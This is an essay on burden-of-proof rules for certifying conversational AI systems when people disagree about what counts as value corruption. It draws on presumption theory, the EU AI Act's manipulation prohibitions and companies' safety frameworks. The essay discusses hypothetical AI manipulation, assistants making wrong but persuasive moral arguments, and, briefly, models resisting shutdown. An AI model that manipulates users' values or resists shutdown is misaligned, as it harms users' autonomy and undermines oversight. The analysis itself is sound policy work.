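# The burden of proof in certifying AI systems when people disagree about what counts as harm

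## What a burden of proof does, and what it cannot do

A burden of proof is the duty to establish a point. Whoever carries it loses if the point isn't established, even if the other side has established nothing either. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, but something like it applies wherever people must decide on incomplete evidence, as when an agency licenses a drug or an airworthiness authority approves an aircraft. A newer case is the certification of AI systems, in which a regulator or an approved body formally decides that a developer may release a system or that people may use it. Someone must show either that the system is safe or that it is dangerous, and a default must settle the matter when nobody shows either. The usual arguments about who should carry the burden assume that the parties agree on what harm is, but they often disagree when an AI system talks to people about how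 to live.

### The parts of a burden

Suppose a passenger breaks a wrist when a train brakes hard, and sues the railway company for negligence. The passenger starts with a *burden of production*, the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider the question. A medical report and a witness to the braking would probably meet it. If the passenger brings no evidence, the judge dismisses the claim.

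Suppose the passenger brings enough evidence, and both sides call their witnesses. The passenger now carries the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince the decision-maker. A court must give judgment even when the evidence is evenly balanced, and in that case the passenger loses. The *standard of proof* is a separate rule that sets how strong the passenger's proof must be. In an ordinary civil case, the passenger must show that negligence is more likely than not. A prosecutor who charged the driver with a crime over the same event would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that left the court 70 per cent sure would win the passenger damages but would not be enough to convict the driver.

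A *presumption* is something the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. Some legal systems presume that a carrier was negligent whenever a passenger is harmed on board. The passenger then has to prove only the injury, and the carrier has to answer with evidence, such as maintenance records. Godden and Walton (2007) point out in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* that a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production to the other side, not the burden of persuasion. A carrier that produces credible records therefore removes the presumption without proving that it was careful, and the court goes back to weighing the question of negligence on the ordinary standard.

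### Why anyone presumes anything

Outside the law, discussions of the burden of proof usually start with Richard Whately, an English clergyman whose *Elements of Rhetoric* took up the subject in its third edition, of 1830. Whately called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He denied that a presumption is an estimate of probability. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent holds only that the accusers must prove their case. It does not judge innocence likely, and it does not take innocence for granted, or it would release the prisoner at once. Whately compared the side that enjoys a presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but lose if they march out to fight. An innocent man makes that error if he tries to prove his innocence when he could simply challenge his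 accuser to prove the charge, and his incomplete proof may even raise suspicion.

Several of the cases Whately then listed bear on AI, and they conflict. He held that every existing institution has a presumption in its favour, since change is not a good in itself and whoever wants one should show cause. A new AI system is a change, so its developer would carry the burden. But Whately also held that every restriction is in itself an evil that its defenders must justify, and a licensing requirement is a restriction. The legal scholar Randy Barnett has built a constitutional doctrine on a similar idea. The "presumption of liberty" described in *The Power of Presumptions* (Barnett, 1994) would require the government to show that any restriction on the rightful exercise of a liberty is necessary and proper. Whately also presumed books harmless until somebody proved something against them, and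 a conversational assistant, which affects people mainly through words, resembles a book at least as much as it resembles a drug.

Whately thought that a moderate portion of common sense would show where a presumption lies. Godden and Walton find this inadequate because he never explains what justifies a presumption or how to rank two that conflict. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, goes further and sees an arbitrary system that served to justify Whately's own religious beliefs. A more useful objection here comes from the logician Alfred Sidgwick, whom Godden and Walton quote at length. Sidgwick argued in 1884 that presumptions work as rules, and that rules need an authority competent to frame them. Because open argument has no such authority, as courts do, telling an opponent that the burden lies with him is merely asking a favour. Certification resembles a court in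 its procedure, since a legislature can create a regulator and tell it whom to believe by default. It is much less clear whether anyone has comparable authority over what counts as a corrupted moral outlook.

In "On Presumption" (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit supplied the justification that Whately had left out. Her presumption rules are for a person who must act, and whose action depends on a fact they cannot find out. The rules have the form: given that *p*, proceed as if *q* were true, unless you have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. For example, if a man has been missing for seven years without word, a judge should proceed as if he were dead. The judge may privately suspect that the man is living abroad under another name, because the rule governs only what the judge does. Matida's *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción* (2016)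 quotes her as saying that presumptions supply "a procedure for decision by default".

A need to decide does not by itself favour one default over another, and Ullmann-Margalit looked for the reasons that do. Sometimes *q* usually follows *p*, as death usually explains a seven-year silence. Sometimes a presumption merely gives the inquiry a good place to start, which is how she read the presumption against the railway. The reasons she thought most important concern the errors themselves. Lawmakers who presume innocence prefer acquitting the guilty to convicting the innocent, and they would keep the rule even if most defendants were guilty. A presumption of this kind is a choice, made before anyone has seen the evidence, about which way to be wrong. (How much worse one error has to be before it justifies a lopsided rule is a calculation of its own.)

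Matida objects that Ullmann-Margalit was wrong to give every presumption a triggering fact *p*. The objection matters here because the default in a licensing scheme needs no trigger and applies to every system from the day its developer finishes it.

### The same parts in a decision to certify

Suppose a company runs a conversational assistant that millions of people use every day for letters, homework and, increasingly, advice. Surveys at the start and end of a year show that users now give less weight to loyalty towards family and congregation, and more to the interests of strangers. The moral views of people who don't use the assistant have changed less. The company now applies to a regulator to certify the next version.

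When a company applies to a regulator for a certificate and neither side offers evidence, the outcome depends on the default rule. Under licensing, the company gets no certificate, even if the regulator finds no fault. Under open release, the company may sell its assistant unless the regulator shows that it is dangerous. The default also applies while the regulator is deciding, so a six-month delay keeps the assistant from users under licensing but leaves it available under open release.

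Regulators can also assign the parts of the burden separately, as courts do. A rule might let the company release its assistant unless a consumer group produces the survey, in which case the company would have to answer it. The rule might require the company to show only that harm is less likely than not, or to show with near certainty that harm will not occur. These are procedural choices that a legislature can make without knowing anything about the particular assistant.

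The example is invented, but the worry behind it predates today's assistants. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argued in 2018 that even "aligned" AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, could corrupt human values without intending to. His argument starts from a known weakness of machine-learning systems. An image classifier that performs well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, or on ones altered slightly to fool it. Human values also took shape in a limited range of circumstances, and outside that range people's moral judgments may be close to random. AI could push people outside it by giving them power or novelty faster than their moral development can keep up, or by offering pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments while sincerely trying to help. One reply is that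 people, unlike image classifiers, can stop and reason explicitly about a case that feels strange. That gives some protection, but a persuasive bad argument works by misleading explicit reasoning.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful in the comments on a later essay by Wei Dai, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Shah argued that overseers who care about getting philosophy right will think about value drift, since many people already do. If they are cautious and make this clear to an AI that accepts their correction, the AI should take care not to corrupt them. Wei Dai replied that competition pushes providers to serve whatever users demand, and that an AI that refers its doubts to an overseer may corrupt the overseer through the questions it asks. One of the two technical remedies Wei Dai favoured would require an AI that can tell good arguments from merely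 persuasive ones. Neither of them had data, and the exchange does not settle how likely the problem is. It does show that a regulator could not certify the assistant on the basis of the company's good intentions, because the worry applies even if the company means well.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about the criterion

Two people can disagree about the facts, such as whether the assistant changed what users care about. Perhaps people whose views were already shifting were more likely to use it, or perhaps a war or an election changed everybody's views and changed its users' views more. Or they may agree that the assistant caused the drift, and agree on its size, but disagree about whether it is a harm. A user's pastor sees people losing their sense of what they owe to those closest to them, while a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, sees moral progress. They disagree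 about the *criterion*, the definition of harm against which the regulator judges the system. *Value corruption* means a change for the worse in what users care about, caused by an AI system, and the two dispute what makes a change "for the worse" (rival definitions differ a good deal).

An ordinary burden rule works well when the facts are in doubt. Someone states a question, such as whether the assistant caused the drift, and the parties bring their evidence. The regulator compares that evidence with the standard of proof. If the evidence falls short, the party with the burden loses, so the procedure can end even if nobody knows the true answer.

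The same procedure cannot settle a disagreement about the criterion of harm, and some notation helps show where it fails. Let *E* be the evidence, *C* a criterion of harm, and P(harm | *E*, *C*) the probability that the assistant does harm given both. Let the standard of proof be 0.9. If the developer carries the burden, the regulator approves the assistant only when P(no harm | *E*, *C*) is at least 0.9. If the regulator carries it, the regulator refuses approval only when P(harm | *E*, *C*) is at least 0.9. Now suppose the probability of harm is 0.4. The developer can show safety only to 0.6 and the regulator can show harm only to 0.4, so neither can meet the standard, and the placement of the burden decides the case. The assistant stays off the market if the developer carries the burden and goes on sale if the regulator does.

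If the evidence improves until no doubt about the facts remains, the probability of harm is either 0 or 1 under any criterion precise enough to apply. The regulator approves at 0 and refuses at 1 under both rules, so moving the burden or raising the standard from 0.9 to 0.99 changes nothing. But the pastor and the utilitarian still disagree as much as before. Suppose users never asked for the drift but endorse it when someone explains how it came about. A regulator who counts every lasting, unrequested change in moral outlook as harm will refuse the certificate, while one who counts only changes that informed users would reject will grant it. The two regulators share the evidence, the standard and the burden, and differ only in *C*, which is not part of any burden rule.

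The theorists of presumption built this limit into their definitions, mostly without dwelling on it. Ullmann-Margalit addressed her rules to people whose decision turns on a "factual question", and held that only information bearing on that question can rebut a presumption. She and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later treated presumptions as one of several strategies for making decisions easier and reducing mistakes, in Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), *Second-Order Decisions*. Sunstein (2023), in a later chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, advises choosing the strategy that minimizes the combined costs of deciding and of error. He defines errors as suboptimal outcomes, "whatever the criteria for deciding what is optimal". That definition is sensible for a general theory, but it means that someone else has to supply the criteria.

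Courts do so routinely. In the railway case, the law supplies the test of reasonable care, the judge settles disputes about what the test means, and the burden of proof applies only to whether the company met it. The regulator facing the assistant has no settled test. It also cannot get one by presuming in favour of prevailing opinion, as Whately did, because prevailing opinion is what changed. Whately observed that such presumptions change sides. Christianity had the burden of proof when it was new, and its critics had it by his own day. Here, the presumption would favour the users' old views at the start of the year, but by the end the burden would fall on anyone who called the new views a corruption.

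So someone must also defend a criterion, and a legislature can assign that task. It could require the company, the regulator or whoever objects to the assistant to propose a definition of harm and justify it. It would also need a default in case no definition holds up. The assignment matters because a company free to define harm as whatever makes users complain will nearly always pass. An objector could instead define harm as any change in moral outlook, which is so broad that even a good novel could be blocked. A duty to defend a criterion also requires a test of whether the defence succeeds, such as a legislative vote, broad public agreement or survival against stated objections. People can dispute that test too, and the regress stops only where some body has the authority to stop it, which is Sidgwick's point again.

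The main current approaches divide these tasks differently. One requires developers to show safety before release, while another requires those who would restrict a system to show harm. A third shifts the burden to the developer once someone has produced some evidence of danger. A fourth has the developer present a structured argument for safety to an assessor. A fifth applies the burden only to harms that everyone recognises, and a sixth leaves it unallocated until there is an agreed criterion.

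## What corrupting users' values could mean

When people say that an AI system has changed its users' values for the worse, they may mean at least four different things. Some mean that the values have moved too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone. Others mean that the users would not endorse the change on reflection. Others mean that the change came about through manipulation, which bypasses reason. Still others mean that the new values are worse by an ethical standard that doesn't depend on what the users think. Whoever carries the burden of proof would need different evidence to prove each of these claims.

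An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. Anna, a Catholic in her forties, goes to Mass every Sunday and prays every night. She starts using a conversational assistant to prepare for her parish reading group, and soon she is asking it most evenings about things like when the gospels were written and why God would allow suffering. This continues for six months. The assistant answers accurately, sets out the views of believers and sceptics whenever she asks, and never urges her in either direction. By the end she no longer goes to Mass or prays. She is content, though she misses some of the people.

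Suppose everyone also agrees on what would have happened without the assistant, which nobody could normally know so well. Anna would have kept practicing her faith. If she had talked to a well-read friend instead, she would have moved in the same direction a little more slowly. Suppose too that she wrote in her diary at the start that losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her. Her priest, her sister and the regulator have all read the diary and the transcripts, and they agree on all the facts.

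### Values that move too far or too fast

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the most exact version of this idea. It argues that people's preferences always form partly through interaction with tools, teachers and one another, so a system people use every day will inevitably shape those preferences. It therefore proposes limiting the system's influence instead of forbidding it, and calls this limit *bounded influence*.

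Let θₜ stand for everything a person prefers at time *t*, from passing wants to settled values. Let π be the system's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions, and let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison. The gap between the two at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here E[θₜ | π] is the preference state to expect at time *t* under policy π, and *d* is some measure of distance. The system is acceptable only if

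Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ caps the gap at each step.

In Anna's case, whether the assistant passes depends on the baseline. Here θ is a single number between 0 and 1, the importance she gives to religious practice, measured monthly. She starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 a month, to 0.2. The monthly cap δ is 0.2 and the total budget *B* is 1. If the baseline is no assistant, she would have stayed at 0.8. The monthly gaps then grow from 0.1 to 0.6 and add up to 2.1, so the assistant exceeds the cap in the third month and the budget in the fifth. If the baseline is the well-read friend, she would have gone to 0.75, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The gap never exceeds 0.1 and the total is 0.55, so the assistant passes.

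Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education, and they accept that the right choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction or violence. Suppose an assistant spent the same six months talking a young man out of joining a violent movement. That would also count as a large influence under the formula, because a distance doesn't show whether a change is for the better. To excuse the assistant, a regulator would have to decide that the young man had been heading somewhere bad, and then decide whether Anna had been too. A purely numerical limit had seemed to make that judgment unnecessary.

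The formula also needs repair before anyone could apply it. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far apart the two paths may be at any one time, so a system could cause the full permitted gap on the first day. And because the formula compares expected states, it might show no gap for a system that was equally likely to make Anna more or less devout, however strongly the system moved her.

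To prove corruption in this sense, someone would have to show how a person's values would have changed without the AI. A randomised trial can estimate that for a group, but not for Anna, who lived through those six months only once. People's answers to moral questions also vary without any AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and they changed it more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A regulator who compared one user's answers before and after using an AI, and allowed less change than that, would mistake ordinary variation for the AI's influence.

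In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define harm using a similar open term. They want developers to supply mathematical guarantees that a system meets a safety specification, which may need a formal account of harm. Their account uses a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that let one work out what would have followed if a variable had been different. They add a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a *default utility*, the level that is normal for the situation. An event causes harm if the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

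Anna's priest might rate her present life at 0.2 and her old one at 0.9, and he would find harm at almost any default. Her sister, who left the Church years ago, might rate them at 0.8 and 0.7, and she would find no harm at any default, because by her ratings Anna's old life was worse. A neighbour who thinks Anna has lost a little, and rates them at 0.6 and 0.7, cannot answer without knowing the default, meaning what counts as normal. If normal is how Anna was doing before (0.7), the assistant harmed her. If normal is how an ordinary adult gets on (say 0.5), the assistant did not harm her.

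The default utility therefore matters here in much the same way as the baseline policy does in bounded influence. But Kanwal and Tran can measure a distance without making the moral judgment of whether Anna is better or worse off, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues must rate every outcome before they can start. Because they do, they never have to count an improvement as a harm. They present their definition as a starting point and acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate with disputed edge cases. One requirement they cite as hard to formalise is that a chatbot should never give harmful advice.

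### Changes the person would not endorse

A regulator who doesn't want to rate other people's lives could ask Anna whether she endorses the change in her values. This approach defines corruption as a change the person would not endorse on reflection, but Anna's answer depends on when someone asks her.

Kanwal and Tran's second constraint, *reflective endorsement*, requires that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end, stay below a set tolerance. Anna, shown the transcripts today, wouldn't change anything, so the assistant passes. But the assistant helped form the preferences by which she judges it, and a system that changed people thoroughly enough would always have their approval afterwards. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on the date of the evaluation, and they mention a longer window as an alternative. That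 would catch a change that Anna comes to regret next year, but it would still miss any change she never regrets.

When she wrote the diary, Anna would have called the outcome a disaster. People sometimes give an earlier self authority over a later one, as when someone hands over the car keys before an evening's drinking. This makes sense because people judge better sober than drunk, but nobody has shown that Anna judged better before the six months than after them. If an earlier self's disapproval were enough to make a change count as corruption, most religious conversions would qualify, and so would much education.

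A cautious regulator might require both selves to approve. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule from work by Carroll and colleagues on preferences that change over time. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences under consideration. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in realistic settings the rule would often recommend only inaction. In Anna's case, the assistant would have had to stop answering her questions about the gospels.

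Another option is to ask what Anna would think if she had all the relevant information and plenty of time. This helps only if the earlier and present Anna would reach the same conclusion, and they may not. The earlier Anna might decide that her faith never rested on the dating of a text, while the present Anna might decide that it should have rested on something of the kind. Keswani and colleagues face the same problem when they ask which preference an AI should learn from someone whose moral choices have changed. They consider the earlier preference, the later one, both, an average and neither, and they think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. It is rarely possible to tell which from the choices alone. Some of their participants seemed to consider fewer features of the patients over time, while the changes in others' choices looked random.

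The evidence needed varies just as much. If a company had to show that the later self endorses the change, it could use a satisfaction survey. To show what the earlier self would have said, it would need a record from before the first conversation, and few users keep a diary as explicit as Anna's. Nobody can observe what an ideally informed Anna would say.

### Changes that bypass reason

Under the manipulation definition, the regulator considers how Anna's values changed and ignores what they became. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from persuasion at length. They describe manipulation as working mostly through covert techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, leading people to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them. They describe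 persuasion as open about its aims and based on relevant, accurate information that people can weigh for themselves, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

By that test nobody manipulated Anna, because the assistant told her the truth, gave her both sides and had no hidden purpose. Her priest could accept this finding as readily as her sister could. The main attraction of the definition is that people who disagree about God can still agree about whether someone was manipulated.

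They would agree less readily if the case were more ambiguous. The Commission counts some influences as manipulative if people cannot control or resist the effect, even when they notice the influence. An assistant that is warm, patient and available at two in the morning may just be pleasant to use, or it may be exploiting a lonely person's need for company. The design of the product matters as well as what the assistant writes. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the system's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how designers have set it up to present information, frame options and ask for input. If the company had sent Anna a notification every night at the hour when she used to pray, her priest would have a much better argument, but a regulator who read only the transcripts would not see the notifications.

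A larger difficulty is that people can reason their way to a change in values and still go wrong. Wei Dai worries that an AI could sincerely offer wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, corrupting users' values without manipulating them. Kanwal and Tran address part of this problem by requiring that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not get worse on average. The assistant would have broken this rule if it had given Anna false dates for the gospels. But the rule excludes moral disagreement, so it would allow a bad argument about suffering.

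Proving manipulation would require identifying a technique and showing that it worked. This is the most practical of the four definitions to investigate because the conversations and the product's design both leave records. One study has already searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for related patterns. However, the records belong to the company, and manipulative techniques aren't always recognizable in them.

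### Values that are worse by an independent standard

Anna's priest objects mainly to her new values themselves, not to the speed or method of the change. He thinks she has lost something of great value and is wrong to be content about it. He could be right even if the change was slow, honest and welcome. English courts once had to make a comparable judgment in obscenity cases, when they decided whether a book tended to "deprave and corrupt" its readers.

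The independent standard need not be religious. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, and it draws on research that defines flourishing to include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. Surveys can roughly measure most of these. Suppose that Anna's health is unchanged, her life satisfaction is slightly higher, her sense of purpose is about the same, and her close relationships have suffered because most of her friends were in the parish. Even if everyone accepts these scores, whether she is flourishing less depends on how much weight friendship gets relative to life satisfaction, and on whether the list is complete. A believer would say that it omits the most important relationship, the one with God.

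Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that what makes a good life varies with culture, personal development and circumstances, although some patterns, such as the importance of social connection, appear across countries. They also warn that a system built to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if it hides its own moral assumptions, steers users towards a narrow set of values and calls the steering benevolent. They propose letting users and communities decide what the system should aim at. For instance, a person might authorise an assistant to hold them to long-term goals they set themselves. This is sensible, but it again makes the answer depend on what the person endorses. Anna could have authorised the assistant in January to protect her faith, and withdrawn the authorisation in June.

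Under this definition, someone would have to prove a moral claim. Surveys can show that Anna sees fewer friends, but not how much that matters. This is also the only one of the four definitions under which the young man who gave up violence plainly improved. A regulator who refuses to use any independent standard will have trouble explaining why his assistant did well.

Anna's priest and her sister can therefore agree on everything in the file and still disagree about whether the assistant corrupted her. Moving the burden of proof wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Under the manipulation definition, the company wins whether the burden falls on it or on the regulator, because the transcripts show that the assistant didn't manipulate her. The company loses either way under the bounded influence definition if the baseline is having no assistant and the limits are set as above.

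### How current rules word the harm

The European Union uses a manipulation definition and adds a requirement of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets three conditions. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

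The Commission does not require intent, so the prohibition can apply even if a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters rewarded them. But the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and do not include a change of values. It mentions "value- and opinion-formation" as something that subliminal techniques can influence. It also warns that exploitative services could shape children's values, but the significant harm it then names is physical and psychological. Anna's case does not meet the prohibition's first requirement, because the assistant used no forbidden technique. Even if it had, her contentment would make significant harm hard to show.

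One of the Commission's own examples shows how much the harm condition depends on agreement about what is good for people. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier life and away from habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. If a chatbot used the same techniques to steer people away from prayer, and its makers sincerely believed this would improve users' lives, the Commission's reasoning would give no answer until somebody decided whether giving up prayer is a benefit, a loss or neither. The smoking example also relies on an independent standard of what is good for people, but that standard is easy to overlook because nearly everyone shares it.

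The Commission does not set out a burden of proof for these cases, but the rule leaves most of the work to the authorities. Companies do not need a certificate of non-manipulation before release. National market surveillance authorities must investigate the facts of each case, and anyone may lodge a complaint with them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, also stresses case-by-case assessment and describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. The Commission reads the prohibitions narrowly because fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

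Causation is easier for the authority to establish, because it needs to show only a plausible or reasonably likely link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, and the harm need not have happened yet. The Commission would not treat the system as deploying manipulative techniques if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely harm.

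A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's examples of such situations include membership of a religious minority. Under this rule, the authority need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, and the Commission favours a precautionary approach where the harm to such groups is uncertain. If Anna had belonged to a small, marginal sect, her priest's case might have been slightly easier to prove, but he would still have had to show exploitation and significant harm.

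A separate European code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess themselves. The risk concerns the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so one parishioner's change of mind is well outside it.

Companies' frameworks differ on whether to track persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tracks it as harmful manipulation. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. When Google DeepMind introduced the category in September 2025, Axios' *Google AI risk document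 spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a representative who said the company had developed new evaluations for it. In a study along these lines, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions (a baseline without AI, explicit AI steering or non-explicit AI steering) and measured their attitudes before and after.

The company has picked a baseline, and it also allows itself to consider what rival models can already do. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. By that reasoning, if all the industry's assistants shifted people's values in the same direction, the industry could find that no single assistant made a difference. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, which involves someone using a model against others, and nobody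 was using Anna's assistant that way.

Google DeepMind requires an argument for safety once a model reaches the critical level, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. The company therefore carries the burden of proof, but it also judges whether it has met that burden. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

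OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it from the tracked risks in April 2025, leaving it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion.

### Whether one definition could win agreement

The manipulation definition is the best candidate for common ground, and the EU has legislated on it. But people agree on it partly because it leaves out the kind of case they disagree about. Anna's priest doesn't think her loss is any smaller because an honest assistant caused it, so he rejects a definition of harm that ignores where she ended up. Her sister thinks that judging harm by the priest's idea of a good ending takes the decision away from Anna.

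Each definition partly answers the question that divides the priest and the sister. Limits on distance protect the life a person already leads. A test of endorsement lets the individual decide, and a test of manipulation favours people who think a fair process justifies its result. An independent standard favours whoever shares it. The priest and the sister would therefore have to settle much of their original disagreement before they could agree on a definition. This is the strongest reason to doubt that any one definition will be generally accepted, and better drafting would not remove it. Kanwal and Tran reach a similar point from the technical side, writing that once a model allows for changing preferences, alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes count as improvements.

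The doubt isn't conclusive, because people of incompatible faiths have agreed on laws of religious freedom, and patients and doctors with very different ideas of a good life have agreed on informed consent. A standards body could also adopt a definition by vote, and people might get used to it. But those earlier agreements didn't concern a product that could change the minds of the people making them. If millions of users have conversations like Anna's, more voters will come to share her sister's view of what counts as corruption. The priest could then object that the assistant had influenced the choice of the test the regulator uses to judge it.

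## The developer must show safety before release

On the precautionary view, a developer must show that a system is safe before anyone may sell or use it. Most countries already treat new medicines and aircraft this way. One reason for regulators to decide before release, rather than wait for complaints, is that if a popular assistant can change what its users count as corruption, few of them may still want to complain.

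### Why developers would carry the burden

A developer earns money from releasing a system, while users and bystanders bear much of the harm it causes. This tempts the developer to release the system before testing it enough. If the developer has to prove safety first, it pays for the tests out of the money it expects to make from the release.

The developer also knows the system best. Its engineers chose the training data, and it holds the conversation logs and internal test results, which a consumer group would have to reconstruct from outside. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) adds that developers often have far more resources than the authorities supervising them, and that jobs and growth are easier to count than the damage from discrimination or disinformation, so an official who has to prove harm starts at a disadvantage. A developer that cannot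 yet show safety can also hold the system back or try it on a few hundred volunteers, whereas people already harmed by a released system can no longer decline it.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a system's risks. If the regulator has to prove danger, a company may be better off not running a study that could reveal it. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to run the study, because it can't sell the system until it does.

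If regulators wait until after release, people can suffer whether they remove a system or leave it in use. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, an AI companion app, in February 2023 and against ChatGPT in March. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they note that many users suffered emotional distress when it intervened. The problem is worse when a system changes its users' values. In January, Anna, the churchgoer in the earlier example, would have welcomed a ban on an assistant that was going to make her lose her faith, but by June she would have resented the ban.

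These reasons are better grounds for making the company prove the facts than for making it justify a criterion of harm. The company knows how often its assistant discusses religion after midnight, but it knows no more than Anna's priest about whether faith is worth keeping. Someone could accept the whole argument and still conclude only that the company must prove what its assistant does to people, while others decide which of those effects are harmful. Precautionary proposals usually go further and require proof that the product does no harm.

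### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It doesn't require a ban or mention a burden of proof, and a government that wants to restrict something must still argue that the restriction is cost-effective.

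The idea is older than the declaration. *Precautionary Principle*, a short history of the idea, traces it to the conservationist Aldo Leopold in 1949 and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill in 1965. Hill, who was concerned with the standard of proof, thought slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they liked.

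In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version. According to the text published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement omits Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It assigns the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and considers the alternatives, including doing nothing.

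Weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's, allow a regulator to act despite uncertainty. Strong versions, like the Wingspread Statement's, require the regulator to act until the proponent has shown the activity is safe. Suppose a regulator thinks an assistant has a 10 per cent chance of doing serious harm. Under a weak version, the regulator may grant a certificate, or refuse one if the benefits of refusing seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Under a strong version with any demanding standard of proof, the regulator must refuse.

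Even the Wingspread version applies only when an activity raises a threat of harm. The statement doesn't specify who has to show the threat or how good the evidence must be. If any imaginable threat is enough, the burden falls on the developer of every new product. If an objector has to bring evidence first, the rule is close to one that shifts the burden to the developer only once that evidence appears. The statement also doesn't define "harm", which would cause more trouble for values than it does for health and the environment, where people mostly recognise damage when they see it.

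A UNESCO commission on the ethics of science tried to fix the definition in 2005. New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* quotes the commission's version, which applies to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". The commission defined morally unacceptable harm as harm that threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or falls on people without adequate regard for their human rights. This version explicitly makes the trigger partly moral.

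### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein gave the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that regulation creates risks too. If a government refuses permission for a nuclear power station, people may burn more coal, and if it holds back a drug for more tests, some patients may die waiting. Refusal therefore also raises threats of harm, so its proponents should have to prove that it is safe, which they usually can't. Taken literally, the strong principle rules out approval, refusal and most compromises between them. Sunstein thinks people find it helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. New and vivid dangers come to mind easily, and people feel the loss of something they have more keenly than a gain they never received.

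The objection applies to the assistant. If the regulator refuses the certificate, Anna may keep her faith, but the young man may join a violent movement because he has no assistant to talk him out of it.

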